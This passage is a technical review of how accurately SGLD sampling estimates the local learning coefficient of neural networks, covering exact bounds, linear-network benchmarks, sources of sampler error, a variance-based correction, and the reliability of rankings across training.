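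ReLU makes the spare weights easy to neutralize. A spare unit outputs zero if its incoming weights and bias are negative and the previous layer's outputs are nonnegative. Spare layers can use positive weights and biases, which keep their useful units in the linear range of ReLU. The last layer then undoes the linear map that the spare layers apply.

Raw inputs can be negative, so negative weights may not switch off spare units in the first hidden layer. If the inputs are bounded, a sufficiently negative bias switches these units off, and λ_ReLU is then half the number of parameters in the true network. If the inputs are unbounded, the bound is larger because some of the spare units' outgoing weights must also be close to zero.

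A true network with one bounded input, ten hidden units and one output has 31 weights and biases, so the bound λ_ReLU is 15.5. The bound is the same for a model with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, which has 91,201 parameters. The proof does not use the freedom to rescale each of the ten true units. Using it would leave 21 restricted directions and lower the bound to 10.5.

The bound has no matching lower bound, and it doesn't apply to the local coefficient at a chosen solution. Nagayasu and Watanabe can turn it into a bound on generalization error only by assuming that this error has a regular expansion in 1/n.

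Muta and Imaizumi prove that, for analytic models, the local coefficient at a local minimum of the population loss is at least half the rank of the matrix of second derivatives there. This holds because the loss rises at least quadratically in as many directions as the rank. The argument requires only that the loss have continuous second derivatives, so a version for volume exponents also covers many ReLU networks. For a model of exactly the true size, with ten kinks at different places inside the input range, the rank is 21, so the lower bound is 10.5. This equals the improved upper bound, so the local coefficient is known exactly without Hironaka's theorem.

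Muta and Imaizumi compared estimated coefficients with second derivatives in ReLU networks, and the results did not clearly support their inequality. They attribute this to ReLU not being analytic, but their choice of test points may also have contributed. The true function was zero, and at four of the five points at least one unit in the last hidden layer had all its incoming weights equal to zero. With one hidden layer, such a unit is at the kink of ReLU for every input, so some mixed second derivatives of the population loss do not exist and the rank in the theorem is undefined.

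## How well sampling recovers coefficients that are known exactly

Sampling error is another possible reason why Muta and Imaizumi's ReLU estimates did not clearly follow their bound, and it is hard to rule out when nobody knows the true coefficient. Running the sampler again doesn't help much, because chains that start at the same weights and use the same step size, temperature and localization share the same systematic errors and can all give nearly the same wrong value. To check whether consistent estimates are also correct, researchers need networks whose coefficients have been derived exactly.

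### The first large test

Aoyagi's formula gives the exact learning coefficient of deep linear networks of any size, so these networks can be used to test sampling. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand weights to about 100 million. They drew the number of layers and the width of each layer at random, with 2 to 40 layers of 500 to 3,000 units each in the largest class. They filled the weight matrices with standard normal random numbers and then, with probability one half, reduced each matrix to a random rank. The resulting weights were the true parameter, and SGLD started there. The inputs were uniform random numbers between −10 and 10, and the targets were the network's own outputs without noise.

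The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range of sizes, including when Furman and Lau first trained a network by gradient descent and started the sampler where training had stopped. When sampling failed, the chain had diverged. Because of failed chains and limited computing resources, each of the five smaller size classes has 93 to 100 experiments and the largest has 54. Furman and Lau tuned the sampler's step size once per size class, and the acceptance rates show that it was too large for some networks.

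The test compares the global coefficient, given by Aoyagi's formula, with the sampler's estimate of the local coefficient at a randomly chosen minimum. Furman and Lau acknowledge this flaw; they expected the two coefficients to be close but did not know that they were. A direct calculation shows that they can differ. If the first of two 100 by 100 matrices has rank 10 and the second is invertible, small changes to the first can move all 10,000 entries of the product independently, and the local coefficient is 5,000. The global coefficient for a product of rank 10 is 3,987.5, so a perfect local estimate would look 25 percent too high. If both matrices have rank 10, the two coefficients agree.

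The example also shows that some of these networks are easier tests of the sampler than they seem. Where the local coefficient is 5,000, K is quadratic in 10,000 directions and flat in the rest, so estimating the coefficient only requires counting the directions that are not flat. In a two-layer network with equal widths, this happens whenever at most one of the two matrices loses rank. Only cases where both matrices lose rank test the sampler on directions in which K rises more slowly than a quadratic.

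### A benchmark for local samplers

In *From Global to Local*, Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland turn this kind of test into a benchmark for samplers. They again use deep linear networks, but with layers of equal width and Gaussian noise added to the targets. Their method generates parameters with different known degrees of local degeneracy within the same network, so the benchmark can test whether a sampler distinguishes two solutions of one model, which is what people use the estimates for in practice.

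They compared five common samplers on models with up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with steeper gradients take smaller steps.

No existing theorem explains why any of these samplers works on such networks. The standard convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than that when the network has two or more layers. They cite a 2011 theorem by Martin Hutzenthaler and colleagues, which implies that the basic Langevin algorithm diverges in this case.

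A model with one weight w and K = w⁴ shows how a sampler can fail globally and still give good local estimates. Without the random noise, an SGLD step of size ε multiplies w by 1 − 2εnβw². If w² is larger than 1/(εnβ), this factor is below −1, so the step overshoots the minimum at 0 and lands further out, and the next step overshoots by more. With nβ = 10,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this happens when |w| is above 10. Typical draws have |w| around 0.1, so a run of realistic length will practically never get there, although an endless one would. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard a proof of local accuracy as an open problem.

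### Where the errors come from

**Step size.** For a single weight with K = ½hw², each step multiplies w by 1 − s, where s = ½εnβh, and adds noise of variance ε. Without localization, the chain settles at an estimate of

1/(2 − s),

whereas the correct value is 1/2. At s = 0.1 the estimate is 0.526, at s = 1 it is twice the correct value, and at s = 2 the chain diverges. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, measured 0.528 and 0.555 in simulations where the formula gives 0.526 and 0.556. Since s is proportional to the curvature h, the steepest directions cause the largest overestimates. A low acceptance rate is a sign of this problem, and the remedy is a smaller step. The appendix by Furman and Lau prints that advice the wrong way round.

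**Chain length.** Starting from the minimum, the same weight reaches a fraction 1 − (1 − s)^(2k) of its final mean loss after k steps. A direction with s = 0.1 settles in about twenty steps. A direction 10,000 times flatter reaches only 18 percent after 10,000 steps, so the estimate is too low. The steepest direction limits the step size, and the flattest determines how long the chain must be at that step size. Preconditioning reduces this problem when the steep and flat directions belong to different weights.

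Strong degeneracy makes the problem worse. For K = w²⁰, the coefficient is 1/20, and with nβ = 1,000 the loss stays negligible until |w| reaches about 0.7. A chain of 10,000 steps with ε = 10⁻⁶ moves only about 0.1 from its start, so its estimate is practically zero. Short chains may explain part of the shortfall in Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues' test, where the SGLD estimates got worse as the degeneracy grew.

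Furman and Lau's claim that extra sampling steps never reduce accuracy holds only if the chain stays near its starting point. A weakly localized chain may eventually move away.

**Minibatch noise.** A gradient computed on a batch of B examples differs randomly from the full gradient, and this difference adds to the noise that SGLD injects on purpose. If v is the variance of a single example's gradient in some direction, the total noise variance grows by a factor of

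1 + ε(nβ)²v/(4B).

For a quadratic loss, the estimate grows by the same factor. With the settings Furman and Lau used for their smallest networks, it rises by 2 percent when v = 1 and nearly triples when v = 100. Their test largely avoids this error because its targets contain no noise, so the gradient of every example is zero at the true parameter. A language model can never fully predict the next word, so the gradients of single examples remain large even at a minimum.

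The chain can drift to a more degenerate parameter if the localization strength γ is too low, but a γ that is too high suppresses directions with curvature well below γ/(nβ). The choice of γ therefore determines which directions count toward the estimate, and a network with a wide range of curvatures may have no value of γ that works for all of them.

**A starting point that is not a minimum.** The estimator subtracts the loss at the starting weights w* from the average loss along the chain. Suppose that a lower minimum lies nearby, with loss L_min and coefficient λ, and that the spring is too weak to keep the chain away from it. The average loss settles near L_min + λ/(nβ), so the estimate is about

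λ − nβ·(L(w*) − L_min).

The estimated coefficient is negative if the starting loss exceeds the minimum by more than λ/(nβ). For λ = 100 and nβ = 10,000, an excess of 0.01 reduces the estimate to zero.

The estimate can be negative even when no minimum is near. On a straight slope with gradient g, the spring and the slope balance at a distance nβ‖g‖/γ downhill, and the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and a gradient of length 0.1, the estimate is −100. This value depends only on the slope and the sampler settings, so it does not measure degeneracy.

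Networks early in training are usually on a slope. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and applied the estimator after every epoch (pass through the data). The average estimate was −3,161 after the first epoch and became positive only between the eighth and ninth.

### A correction for minibatch noise

Estimating λ from the variance of the sampled losses instead of their mean avoids the need for the starting loss. In the idealized case, nβK follows a gamma distribution whose mean and variance are both λ, so (nβ)² times the variance of the loss also estimates λ. Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so the estimate does not depend on the loss at w*. Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 and proved that it converges to the learning coefficient under the usual assumptions.

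Imai's version requires the loss over all the data at every sampled parameter. Minibatch losses also vary randomly between batches, which adds to the variance, and the factor (nβ)² greatly magnifies this addition. Cai estimates the batch noise by evaluating several independent batches at each sampled parameter. The weights are the same for all of them, so any spread in the losses must come from the batches. Subtracting the estimated noise leaves the variance due to the movement of the weights.

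Two functions with λ = 1/2 served as tests. The simulations used nβ = 10,000 and exact gradients, and added random noise to the recorded losses:

| Estimator | K = u² | K = u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, true minimum known | 0.528 | 0.398 |
| Mean, lowest recorded loss used as the minimum | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.83 | 6.68 |
| Variance, corrected | 0.576 ± 0.036 | 0.431 ± 0.096 |

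The noise should add 6.25 to the uncorrected variance, which accounts for nearly all of its error. The corrected values agree with those expected at this temperature, which are 0.554 for u² with the finite step size and 0.425 for u²v² with exact sampling. In the second row, an error of about 0.001 in the minimum loss is enough to ruin the estimate, because nβ multiplies it by 10,000.

In all five MNIST networks, the correction reversed the estimate's trend between epochs 40 and 100. The uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. Batch noise made up 77.5 percent of the uncorrected value at epoch 40.

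Cai proves that the corrected variance is unbiased for any path the chain takes, provided the evaluation batches are independent of those that drive the chain. The correction does not fix errors in the path caused by the step size, the gradient noise or the chain length, and it does not remove the effect of a slope. On a straight slope, the variance estimate is +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is the same size as the error in the ordinary estimate but positive, so a user no longer sees the negative sign that would have revealed the problem. Nobody knows the exact coefficients of the MNIST networks, so only the two simple functions test the method's accuracy.

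### Settings that do not carry over

A good result on one network may be weak evidence about the next. Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, estimated the LLC of a small transformer with squared ReLU activations that had learned modular addition. After a search over a 5 by 5 grid of sampler settings, the estimate for the whole network was 116.7 ± 2.2. The R-hat statistic, which compares the spread between chains with the spread within them and should be close to 1, was 0.99.

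With locked settings, the estimate for a similar transformer with a GELU activation was 157 ± 57, and R-hat was 1.30, well above Shirodkar's limit of 1.1. The chains disagreed so much that the result is hardly usable. Changing the activation function was enough to require a new calibration.

When the sampler was restricted to a single feedforward block of the first network, with all other weights frozen, the estimate was 147 ± 2, again with an R-hat of 0.99. In a regular model, freezing weights can only lower the coefficient. Singular models can be exceptions, but the estimate for the block is a quarter higher than the estimate for the whole network, which suggests that at least one of them is inaccurate despite the narrow error bars.

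For a single dead unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights had both shrunk to almost zero, the estimate was negative, and no setting in the calibration passed. Shirodkar instead measured how fast the network's output changes as the unit's weights grow together from zero. The output grows as the third power of the weights, with one factor from the outgoing weights and two from the squared ReLU. K therefore grows as the sixth power, and the coefficient along that line is 1/6.

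The sampler should have found a different value, however, because the unit has many weights. With 100 incoming and 100 outgoing weights and sufficiently varied inputs, K is comparable to the square of the outgoing vector's length times the fourth power of the incoming vector's length. The coefficient over all 200 weights is then the smaller of 100/2 and 100/4, which is 25.

In another comparison, Shirodkar calibrated the sampler separately for each of 18 checkpoints because no shared settings worked for all of them. Seven still failed, with either a negative estimate or an R-hat above 1.1. Reporting only the successful runs of such a study makes the method look more reliable than it is.

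### From linear networks to transformers

Two tests on small ReLU networks give some evidence that the success on linear networks extends to nonlinear ones. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which uses full gradients and corrects step-size errors by rejecting some moves. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two methods gave nearly identical estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 points. This is good evidence that minibatches and finite steps added little error there. Both methods used the same temperature, so we cannot tell from the comparison how far either estimate was from the limiting coefficient.

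The second test used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU, which leaves the true coefficient unchanged. The estimates stayed the same when Furman and Lau rescaled layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. But they had to choose a matching step size for each layer by hand, which they acknowledge is impossible in practice.

For large transformers, the main independent evidence is the link between LLC estimates and quantization in the Pythia models. Urdshals and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this link. They prove that a two-part code, which first describes a model and then the data, can come within λ log n of the shortest possible average length, to leading order, if the model class contains the true distribution. A solution with a lower coefficient therefore takes less information to specify. But the theorem concerns the exact λ at large n, while the Pythia experiments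 round the weights until the loss rises by 0.5, which is a much coarser operation.

The linear tests had advantages that a transformer trained on text lacks. The networks could represent the true function exactly, the sampler started at or near a true minimum, and the data in the largest test had no noise. The known failures also suggest that nonlinearity and strong degeneracy make sampling harder, since SGLD with untuned settings did poorly even on Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues' two-parameter polynomial networks.

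The success on linear networks shows that a large number of parameters is not in itself an obstacle, but it does not justify assuming that an estimate for a transformer is within a few percent of its true learning coefficient. Furman and Lau likewise say that the accuracy for nonlinear networks will remain an open question until mathematicians derive more exact values.

### Rankings and changes during training

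Many users only need to know which of two networks has the higher coefficient, or whether the coefficient rises during training. If two estimates are too low by the same factor, their order is still correct. The polynomial networks provide some evidence that sampling preserves the order. The estimates fell with every added layer, as the exact values did, but from one layer to five the estimates fell by a factor of more than 100, while the exact values fell by a factor of 31.

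Furman and Lau also tracked linear networks with five inputs and five outputs during training. For each LLC estimate, they replaced the training targets with the network's current outputs, so that the current weights were an exact minimum. Starting from small weights, such a network learns its target matrix roughly one rank at a time, and the estimated LLC rose at each stage as the loss fell.

The estimates rose during training, although the exact coefficient stayed constant. A randomly initialized network of this kind almost surely computes a matrix of rank 5 throughout training, but some of its singular values are tiny at first. At full rank, K is quadratic in 25 directions, so the exact LLC is 12.5 at every checkpoint. The estimates rose because directions that had been too flat to affect them at the sampler's scale became steeper. They were a useful measure of the network's effective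 rank at that scale, which is the relevant quantity in this case.

Rankings fail when the error differs between the networks. If the curvature in a direction grows tenfold during training and s rises from 0.1 to 1, the estimate for that direction nearly doubles, from 0.53 to 1, while its coefficient stays at 1/2. Recalibrating the sampler at each checkpoint would reduce this error, but the estimates would then use different sampler settings, so their other errors might no longer be the same.

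In Cai's MNIST results, the direction of a change sometimes depended on the method. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the ordinary estimate rose by 121, but the same samples gave a fall of 26 when the lowest loss on each path was used as the reference. The uncorrected variance fell by 346 under the strongest localization and rose by 76 under the weakest. The corrected variance was more consistent, rising in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization strength, but the average rise ranged from 5.5 to 101.

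Even a consistent ranking may reflect something other than degeneracy. For networks trained with seven different optimizers, Shirodkar compared the estimated LLC of one block with the sum

½ Σ h_i/(h_i + γ),

where the h_i are approximate curvatures. This has the same form as the localized estimate for a purely quadratic loss. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.82 for the feedforward block and 0.79 for the attention block. With only seven optimizers this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the sampler may mostly have been measuring curvature, which does not affect the exact coefficient unless it is zero.

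Comparisons are most trustworthy between networks with the same architecture and data, at points where training has settled, and when the order of the estimates stays the same under several step sizes and localization strengths. Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments meet the first condition. Varadarajan and colleagues' formula for the query and key matrices would allow a stricter test on an actual transformer component, including whether a sampler correctly orders teachers of different rank.
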